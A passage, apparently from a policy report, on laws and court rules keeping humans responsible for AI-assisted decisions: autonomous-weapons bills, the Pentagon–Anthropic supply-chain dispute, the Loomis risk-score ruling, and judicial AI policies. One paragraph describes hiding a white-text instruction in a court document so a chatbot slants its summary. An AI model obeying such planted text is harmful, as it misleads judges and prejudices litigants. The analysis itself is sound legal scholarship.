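| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Let AI support but not replace human judgment in "high-consequence decisions" | Introduced |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | Require an accountable commander for each engagement with AI-enabled weapons | Introduced |
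| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | Require human judgment and responsibility in the use of autonomous weapons | In a Senate committee's NDAA for fiscal 2027 |

In a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, Senator Elissa Slotkin argued that Congress was "behind" in setting limits on AI and should start with the Pentagon. Her bill would have humans authorise when and how the armed forces use autonomous lethal weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill is broader. Its "high-consequence decisions" include nuclear targeting, support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons, some cyber operations and domestic surveillance, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026).

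Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", including those whose software only makes recommendations. It would give the Pentagon 90 days to write rules on accountability in the chain of command. It would also require commanders to keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", as quoted in The Debrief.

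Senator Mark Kelly's bill has advanced the furthest. He introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June, the day before Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee then added it to its fiscal 2027 NDAA, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told the journal that Congress was responding to a worry about accountability, because the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if an autonomous system killed civilians and no human had clearly made the decision.

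The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Much of this repeats Directive 3000.09, but the directive's central rule requires only that people be able to use their judgment, while the Senate text would require the department to ensure that they do. A statute would also prevent the defense secretary from dropping the requirement when the directive is next rewritten.

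The bill containing this clause stalled over other matters. The committee approved it 18 to 9, but on 14 July a motion to take it up in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46, because such motions need 60 votes. Senate Democrats blocked the bill because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July, and most Democrats opposed it for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill. Democrats had proposed the limits on autonomous weapons and apparently did not object to the one in the Senate bill.

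Leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. If Congress doesn't enact it by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee chairs, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, which probably makes such a clause more likely to return, although Trump could still veto a bill that included it.

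In Congress, a binding rule on lethal force has advanced further than a binding rule on nuclear launch did. The comparison is limited because the two bills are from different years, and Kelly's clause had the advantage of being part of a bill that Congress passes almost every year. Still, the comparison suggests that the nuclear proposal succeeded in 2024 at least partly because it had become a declaration rather than a binding rule.

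### The Autonomous Warfare Command

While the defence bill was stalled, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous and robotic weapons in a speech to junior officers and enlisted troops at Quantico, Virginia, on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reported that the Autonomous Warfare Command would be the military's twelfth combatant command and the first new one since Space Command in 2019. A four-star officer will lead it. Two weeks later, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each of the armed services will also set up a component command.

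The command's job is to build and supply autonomous systems for the rest of the armed forces. Hegseth justified creating it by saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). The newspaper cites estimates that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which helps explain the urgency.

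The announcement did not repeal any rule on human judgment, and supporters of those rules do not necessarily oppose the command. The Senate committee's defence bill would both authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command and require human judgment over autonomous weapons. The command has moved much faster than Kelly's clause, however. Hegseth named interim leaders for the command in his speech, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*, while the clause still needed the approval of both chambers and the president.

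Congress retains some power over the command through its budget. Hegseth asked in the speech for another $350 billion in defence spending, but by late November Republicans saw little prospect of passing it. A smaller budget would slow purchases of autonomous weapons but wouldn't determine who has to approve their targets.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. The Pentagon had begun using Claude that March under a usage policy written for government customers. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes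 from the company's own court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The talks failed, and the dispute became public in February 2026. On 4 March Hegseth sent notices under two procurement laws designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government can apply that label to companies that expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage by adversaries, and had never publicly applied it to an American company. The label stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

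Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers added that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. They said Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic for refusing the contract terms, not for its views on AI safety. Anthropic called the blacklisting retaliation for those views and said it had no chance to contest the decision beforehand. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports these arguments.

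A commander can't plan an operation around software that may refuse a task halfway through. That is a reason to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, made a similar point when she temporarily blocked the designation in March. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. On 27 August she ruled the designation under one of the two laws "illegal and baseless", finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. She also found that officials had kept working closely with Anthropic after portraying it as a threat, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*.

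The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon on the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The judges reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could fear that the company would change the model to block tasks the contract allowed. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since the law before them did not require a bad motive. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from contractors' defence work, while the rest of the federal government may still use it, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

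Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The objection is serious because the majority read the law's word "manipulate" to include arranging or controlling a product, which almost every software supplier does. The government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

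### What a supplier can reserve

A supplier can control whether its own product is used in a decision by refusing to sell it, writing a limit into the contract or training the model to refuse certain tasks. A contract limit depends on the customer's honesty, because the supplier can sue or end the contract only if it learns of a breach. A built-in refusal does not depend on that honesty, but the D.C. Circuit majority treated built-in restrictions as grounds for the Pentagon's fear.

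A supplier can't decide who in the armed forces must approve a strike. If Anthropic refuses to let Claude choose targets, the Pentagon can buy a model from a company that accepts all lawful uses, and the strike can go ahead without a person approving the target. The limit would have more effect if every maker of comparable models insisted on it. But Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business, which gives other companies a strong reason not to insist on the same limit.

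Anthropic's limit also covers only some uses of AI in killing. It bans lethal autonomous warfare but seems to permit decision support. The Washington Post reported that in March, with the dispute already in court, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should make the rules for war. A supplier that can impose a cautious limit could also impose a self-serving one. But a company doesn't take command of the armed forces by declining to sell its product for one purpose, and Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. Under a contract for "all lawful uses", the law sets the only limits. If Congress enacted Kelly's clause, the Pentagon would have to ensure human judgment over its autonomous weapons whichever company's model it used.

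## State v. Loomis and the advisory risk score

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a risk score when they sentence someone, as long as the score does not decide the sentence. A state supreme court can bind every trial judge in its state to such a rule by deciding one appeal, without a treaty or an act of Congress.

### The sentence and the score

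In 2013 Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. They said he had driven the car during the shooting, while Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three but "read them in", which allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing. The maximum sentence for the two crimes he admitted was 17 and a half years.

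Before the sentencing hearing, a corrections officer wrote a background report on Loomis and attached an assessment from COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen COMPAS in 2012 as its statewide assessment tool. The program uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. One part of its report covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. The other part has three bars that show, on a scale from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

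COMPAS compares the defendant with a group of people who have similar histories, so a high score does not mean that this defendant will reoffend. Someone who has never committed a violent offence can still score high for violence if he is young and unemployed, had an early first arrest and has failed on supervision before.

Loomis's three COMPAS risk scores were all high. The background report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He said he was "ruling out probation" because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend".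 Horne sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne refused the request. He said he had used the score only to corroborate his own findings, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same".

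### Three objections on appeal

Loomis argued that Horne's use of the score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A court must sentence a defendant on accurate information, and Loomis objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. He compared his case to that of a Florida man sentenced to death partly because of information his lawyer never saw.

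The justices replied that Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 arrests, so he could correct any mistakes. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

This reply addresses the facts that go into the program but not its formula. Loomis could point out if COMPAS counted an arrest that never happened, but he would have no way of knowing if it gave every arrest twice the weight it deserved. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, written in 2017 after Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, sides with Wisconsin but accepts that a secret formula might contain a flaw that a defendant "cannot effectively counter" with other evidence. It adds that several states, including Ohio and Missouri, avoid this problem by using tools whose variables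 and weights are public.

The research on COMPAS was mixed. A New York study found its predictions satisfactory. A 2007 study for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's offenders. A 2010 study found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own study. The justices said they were in no position to judge this research and responded to the doubts by requiring warnings.

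Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence. Thompson had compared COMPAS to the way car insurers assess groups of drivers, and Loomis argued that a judge should not sentence a person on data about a group. The justices agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence. But they held that a score weighed along with other facts gives the judge more information and helps to fit the sentence to the person. They noted that the corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with such assessments in about 10 per cent of cases, and they expected judges to be as free to disagree.

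Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS takes gender into account. Because the formula is secret, the two sides could not agree on how. Loomis thought that being male raised his score. The state said that the program only compared men with other men, and the Department of Justice pointed out that this could have lowered his score. The justices did not resolve the dispute. They held that a tool that ignored gender would misclassify both men and women, since men reoffend more often on average. They also held that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender.

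Accuracy may not be a good enough reason to use gender in a risk score. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, although the state had statistics to support the difference. That case was about equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination, and Loomis had not made an equal protection claim. The Department of Justice called the use of gender differences in risk scores "a serious constitutional question". The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017) highlighted that passage as a guide to finding a good test case.

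### What a judge may do with a score

Under the Wisconsin ruling, a judge may not use a COMPAS score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether the offender can be safely supervised in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The limit on severity reflects one purpose of sentencing, which is to punish offenders for what they did. Nobody deserves a longer punishment because similar people tend to reoffend. The justices still approved using scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set conditions such as drug tests or electronic monitoring.

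Any background report that includes a COMPAS score must list the limits and give the judge five cautions:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
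- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses overlap. A judge who finds that an offender cannot be safely supervised in the community will usually choose prison, so a score that helps with the finding also helps with the choice. Scores can therefore play some part in deciding who goes to prison, and the ban on using them to determine this seems to mean only that they can't settle it. Much of the rule then depends on what counts as "determinative".

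No justice dissented, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack objected that the main opinion sometimes used "consider" and "rely on" as if they meant the same thing. In her view, a judge may consider a score, that is, observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not rely on it, or depend on it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice drew a similar distinction in its *Brief in Opposition* (2017) when it asked about a judge who considers a score but "does not base the sentence upon" it.

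Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. She wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She also wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get" but had refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe submit a brief.

### Telling a determinative score from a supporting one

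"Determinative" can mean either "sufficient alone" or "enough to change the result". Real judges don't add up points, but suppose one refused probation whenever the reasons against it reached ten points. The seriousness of the crime counts for five, the criminal record for four and the risk score for two. The score is the weakest reason and could never send anyone to prison by itself, but without it the total would be nine and the defendant would get probation. This judge obeyed the rule under the first meaning but broke it under the second.

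The Wisconsin justices did not have to choose between these meanings. Horne had said that the score made no difference, and Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. The "sufficient alone" reading fits the ruling better, because the justices wanted scores to help divert some offenders from prison, which requires a score to change the result in some cases. But that reading is also easier to satisfy, since the judge needs only some other good reasons for the sentence.

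COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a defendant with a high score usually has a record that a judge can cite as an independent reason for prison. Two of Judge Horne's reasons were Loomis's criminal history and his record on supervision, and the COMPAS report included questions about both. These reasons may therefore partly repeat information already counted in the score.

The standard of review also favours the judge. In Wisconsin a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, and appeal courts strongly presume that a sentence is reasonable. The most direct evidence of the score's effect is the judge's own account. When Loomis challenged the sentence, Judge Horne said he would have imposed the same one without the score, although at sentencing he had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. He may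 well have been right, given the crime and the record, but it is hard for anyone to know what they would have decided without information they have already seen.

A transcript may not show what the judge said about the score. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), an earlier Indiana Supreme Court case about risk scores, the court reporter had left some punctuation out of the transcript. The trial judge may have said that the risk of reoffending was "quite high according to" two assessment tools, or he may have stopped at "quite high" and mentioned the tools only to introduce the defendant's treatment needs. The justices could not tell which, but they upheld the sentence because the judge had given plenty of other reasons.

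An appeals court could still overturn a sentence if the judge gave no reason except the score, or treated a high score as an automatic bar to probation. The rule therefore prevents judges from openly letting the program decide. It does much less to stop a judge from writing a full set of reasons after the score has changed the outcome.

### Whether warnings change judges

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, argues that the written cautions are unlikely to make judges more sceptical. The cautions do not specify how much to discount a score. They mention that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but do not name the studies or describe the size of the problem. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among Florida defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants.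 Northpointe disputed that analysis.

The comment also describes pressures on judges to trust the scores. Professional bodies endorse risk assessment, and some states require it. People tend to give more weight to expert-looking numbers than to other evidence. A number can also influence a later judgment even if it is a poor guide, which psychologists call anchoring. Most defendants plead guilty, so the judge never hears the evidence at a trial, and this gives the background report extra influence.

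The point about discounting seems right, because a judge who knows that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, can't correct for the error. The point about pressure is a prediction from general research, and only measurements of judges' decisions could confirm it. Loomis's case gives it some support, since the background report warned against using scores to decide whether to imprison someone, and Horne still cited them when he refused probation. If Horne's later account is correct, though, the score did no harm.

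Supporters of risk scores reply that judges without them still have to guess who will reoffend. A judge who worries about a young man with 12 arrests is already generalising from other people with similar records. The Indiana Supreme Court cited research finding that statistical tools predict risk more accurately than officers do using their own judgment. It concluded that scores can help judges tailor a sentence to the individual, for instance by showing which offenders need treatment and which would do better outside a residential programme.

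This is a good argument for giving judges a prediction, but it does little to justify keeping the formula secret. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS. A state could publish a formula that simple, and defendants could then challenge its weights as well as its inputs. The Harvard Law Review's comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until they have been studied further. Publishing the formula would answer Loomis's objection about secrecy, though the score could still anchor a judge.

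### The rule in other courts

Indiana's justices had been much more enthusiastic about scores than Wisconsin's were. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. He scored 41, in the high-risk category, on a tool called the LSI-R, and received a six-year sentence with two years suspended. The justices held that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance, and that judges may not use it to set the total length of a sentence. But they said judges should consider scores "if possible" when deciding how an offender will serve the sentence.

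This distinction leaves scores with a lot of influence, because how an offender serves a sentence includes how much of it the judge suspends. If a low score persuades a judge to suspend four years of a six-year sentence instead of two, the total length stays the same, but the time in prison falls from four years to two. On the same day, the court considered the case of a man who wanted his fairly low score to count as a mitigating factor, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010). Under the Malenchik ruling the score could not count that way, though he could still have used it to argue for a suspended sentence. Later Indiana appeals have quoted both rulings, as excerpts in vLex's *J.S. v. State* show.

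Loomis took his case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its views in March 2017. The Department of Justice advised against hearing the case, arguing that any constitutional error was probably harmless because Horne would have imposed the same sentence, and that lower courts needed more time to consider the issue. It also described uses of a secret formula that might violate due process, such as hiding the underlying facts from a defendant or letting a score set a "presumptive" prison term.

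The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin* on 26 June 2017, in a one-line order that gave no reasons. Declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's ruling, so the Wisconsin rule did not become a national one.

Iowa's court of appeals went further, holding that a trial judge was wrong to consider risk tools at sentencing because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised them, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018). That holding would have kept risk scores out of sentencing until the legislature or an agency acted. But in December 2018 the state's highest court avoided the constitutional question in three cases, including Gordon's, because the defendants had not raised it at sentencing, as the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018)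 reports.

Guise's case would have been a better test than Loomis of whether using a risk score in sentencing violates due process. The trial judge told Guise that his risk level called for intensive supervision, and rejected his plea agreement "for that reason". The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the sentence without deciding the due process question, because Guise's lawyer had not objected to the score at sentencing. A defendant who wants an appeal court to rule on a score therefore needs a lawyer who objects to it at the sentencing hearing.

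A later Iowa appeal relied on a statute instead of the constitution. Demetrias Martin, convicted of robbery, argued that the state's tool was not the "validated risk assessment" the law required, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Alan Martin*, which lists the case for September 2023. Such a requirement is easier to enforce than the Wisconsin test because a court can read studies to check whether researchers have validated a tool, and doesn't have to work out how much the score influenced the judge.

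## Rules that courts write for their own judges

The Wisconsin rule on risk scores exists because one defendant appealed his sentence. In 2025 and 2026, courts in several countries issued rules on how their own judges may use AI, without waiting for a case. The rules deal mainly with generative AI, software such as chatbots that produces new text or other content. Some courts banned AI from deciding cases. Others let judges use it but hold them responsible for the result. California told each of its courts to adopt its own policy.

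### Two faulty federal orders

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. His order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case. It also misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the dispute, the news site MeriTalk reported. Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued a ruling with misquotations the same summer. Both judges withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

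Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked both judges whether they or their staff had used AI. They replied in October that staff members had used it to help prepare the rulings, which were then issued without the usual review in chambers, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. FedScoop reported that the orders were also posted to the public docket too early.

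A rule that only a judge may decide a case would probably not have prevented the errors in these two rulings. Both were issued under a judge's name, and the reported errors were about facts and quotations, not about who decided the case. But a ruling must also give reasons, and a judge who signs reasons that nobody has checked may have decided the outcome without relying on them.

The federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all their judges on 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order, so his order can't show whether the guidance works. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) wrote in a letter to Grassley that the guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including decision-making, to AI and recommends that users verify everything AI produces. The letter describes the guidance's contents as "suggestions" and "temporary guideposts".

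### Bans on AI in deciding

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat has one of the strictest AI policies, released on 4 April 2026 according to *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026). The policy, which TaxGuru reprinted in full, bans AI from any form of decision-making, judicial reasoning or order drafting, and from bail and sentencing. AI may not write or substantially compose a judgment "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge".

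The Gujarat ban also covers work that comes before the decision. AI may not sort evidence, assess whether a witness is credible or summarise testimony. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons reserved only the decision itself for humans, whereas Gujarat also reserves much of the information gathering and nearly all of the recommending.

The policy's list of permitted uses is hard to reconcile with its ban on using AI "directly or indirectly" to apply the law. Judges may use AI for legal research, for "statutory interpretation" and for preparatory intellectual work that supports a ruling. They may ask it for a structural outline of a judgment, which they must then review and rewrite, and may use it to improve the language of a draft if the reasoning is entirely their own. A judge might ask an approved tool whether a houseboat counts as a dwelling under a tenancy law, check the cases it lists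 and agree with its answer. This seems to be both permitted research and a banned use. The ban overrides the rest of the policy, but a literal reading would leave little of the permitted research. A more workable reading is that AI may find the relevant law and the judge must work out what follows from it.

Gujarat's chief justice, Sunita Agarwal, said in May that the aim was to protect public trust in how judges decide, not to prohibit AI, according to LiveLaw.

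Other Indian courts have issued similar bans. In July 2025 the Kerala High Court barred district courts from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments, according to Storyboard18's *No AI verdicts*. News Arena India reports that the Punjab and Haryana High Court told district judges not to use chatbots to write judgments or even to do legal research. That ban is simpler and easier to understand than Gujarat's, but it gives up any benefit that AI might bring to legal research.

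In June 2026 the Supreme Court of India published a national draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026). It would prohibit courts from reaching an outcome by algorithm "alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI output, so a judge could still use AI advice on a sentence as long as the judge evaluated it independently. The draft is much stricter about risk scores, which it would ban for any purpose, including bail and predictions of reoffending, while Wisconsin lets judges consider them.

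The draft calls these prohibitions absolute. But The Indian Express' *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* explains that they would apply to a High Court and the courts below it only from a date its chief justice chose, so they would not bind Indian courts automatically or uniformly.

### Permission, with the judge responsible

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges in England and Wales and in the tribunals, and their staff. It makes judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name. It describes AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts and for administrative tasks, but does not recommend it for legal research or analysis.

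The firmest sentence about a judge's own work is "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A summary can help a judge find the important pages in a 500-page bundle, but the judge still has to read the bundle. This rule gives some protection against "white text", which a computer can detect but a person can't see. A party could use white text to hide an instruction in a document telling a chatbot to summarise the case in that party's favour, but a judge who read the original would have a chance of noticing that the summary was slanted.

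The guidance does not generally require judges to disclose their research or preparatory work. It also has no general ban on asking AI to suggest an outcome, although this would probably count as using AI for legal analysis, which the guidance advises against.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to every judge and employee of the state's courts. Under the policy, judges "may not delegate their judicial decision-making responsibilities to any other person or entity" and must ensure that AI tools are "never actually engaged" in judges' own decision-making tasks.

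"Engaged" is a broad word, and the policy does not settle whether it covers a case where a judge asks a chatbot which side has the better argument and then makes up her own mind. She has not delegated the decision, but the chatbot has arguably taken part in it.

New York's policy on summaries is less strict than England's. It suggests that summarising may be among AI's most valuable uses, including when someone is preparing "analytical legal writing". It expressly requires a check against the original only if other court staff will rely on the summary or the public will see it. A separate clause requires users to review all AI output for accuracy, which would often mean going back to the document anyway. The policy's examples of drafting include letters, speeches and policy memos, and it calls general-purpose AI programs unsuitable for legal writing and research.

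Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts, approved rules in February 2025 that let judges use generative AI to draft decisions. The judge must interpret, verify and revise the draft and remains fully responsible for it, according to Itabira Online. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the council member who oversaw the rules, promised that nobody would be tried by a robot.

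The council's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) also bans courts from using systems whose results people cannot review, or that make users totally dependent on those results. Courts may not base a ruling on a system that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. They also may not use a system that ranks people by their behaviour or social situation to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible.

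Brazil and Gujarat disagree about whether a judge's review is enough to make AI drafting safe. Brazil treats review as a sufficient safeguard, while Gujarat treats AI drafting as a threat to the judge's reasoning that later review can't remove. Brazil's approach makes sense if the judge decides the result first and uses the software only to write it up. It is riskier if the judge reads the draft before deciding, because a finished text makes one outcome look settled before the judge has considered the others. The reported wording of Brazil's rule requires a judge to revise the draft, but not to decide the result before requesting it.

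### California's instruction to write a policy

The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains a binding rule and a non-binding standard. Rule 10.430 required every state court to adopt a policy on generative AI by 15 December 2025, unless the court banned the technology for its staff and judges. The policy must cover all staff use of AI, but it must cover judges' use only for tasks "outside their adjudicative role", so the rule does not require a policy on how judges use AI to decide cases.

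Standard 10.80 covers judges' use of AI, and every item in it begins with "should". A judge should keep confidential information out of public chatbots, should not use AI to discriminate unlawfully, and should take reasonable steps to correct errors and remove biased content. A judge should also consider whether to disclose the use of AI in content for the public.

Neither text requires the judge to make the decision. A judge could comply with every item in the standard by asking a chatbot to choose between two parties, checking its answer for errors and bias, and adopting it. Other duties might still forbid this. A comment on the standard refers to the state's code of judicial ethics, and the council left ethics questions to the California Supreme Court, according to the Open Legal Blog Archive's *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (2025).

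The disclosure duties are also stricter outside the courtroom. If AI writes all of a public leaflet, the court must label it, but a judge need only consider disclosing the use of AI in a judgment. The leaflet needs no label if a member of staff rewrites a paragraph, because the duty applies only to work that consists "entirely" of AI output.

Local policies let a small rural court and a large urban one choose different tools, but someone with cases in two counties may face two sets of rules. New York's court system adopted one policy for the whole state, which the New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* describes as an attempt to set a uniform minimum standard. Brazil combines the two methods. Its national bans apply to every court, and each court must also write internal guidelines and assess the risk of the tools it uses.

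### What follows a breach

| Text | Who has to follow it | May AI draft a judgment? | Consequence in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat policy | Judicial officers and court staff | No, even if a judge reviews the draft | Disciplinary action for misconduct |
| Indian draft regulations | All courts and tribunals, from dates that chief justices choose | Only with separate written approval | An inquiry and remedies, such as suspending the AI system |
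| English guidance | Nobody strictly; it addresses judges and their staff | No express ban, but advice against AI legal analysis | None |
| New York policy | All judges and court employees | No express ban, but a warning against general-purpose tools | None |
| Brazilian resolution | The courts | Yes, if the judge reviews and revises it | The court must stop using a banned tool |
| California Rule 10.430 | The courts | Does not cover judgments | None |
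| California Standard 10.80 | Nobody strictly; it addresses judges | Yes, with reasonable checks | None |

Only Gujarat's policy expressly threatens to punish people who break the rule. It also says that using AI is no defence to a finding of error or misconduct. The Brazilian resolution and the Indian draft focus on the tool. That works well against a biased scoring system, which a court can switch off, but it does little to stop a judge from signing whatever an otherwise acceptable chatbot produces.

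A judge who breaks a court rule can face consequences even if the rule sets no penalty. An appeal court can overturn the judge's ruling, and New York's policy states that the existing rules on judicial conduct apply fully to the use of AI. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice can hear complaints against judges, according to *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026).

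Wingate's clerk would have broken New York's policy simply by using Perplexity, which is not on its list of approved products. California's standard would have called for Wingate to take reasonable steps to check AI material that others had prepared for him. The English guidance would have called for him to discuss the clerk's use of AI beforehand. In Gujarat, using AI to draft the order would have been misconduct even if every name and quotation had been correct.

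The Gujarat High Court has since faced the same problem outside the judiciary, when a state tax officer admitted that he had used AI to draft an order that relied on non-existent judgments. On 20 August 2026 the court told the state's tax authorities to follow instructions on AI and warned that violations would be contempt of court, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*.

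### Why courts can act quickly

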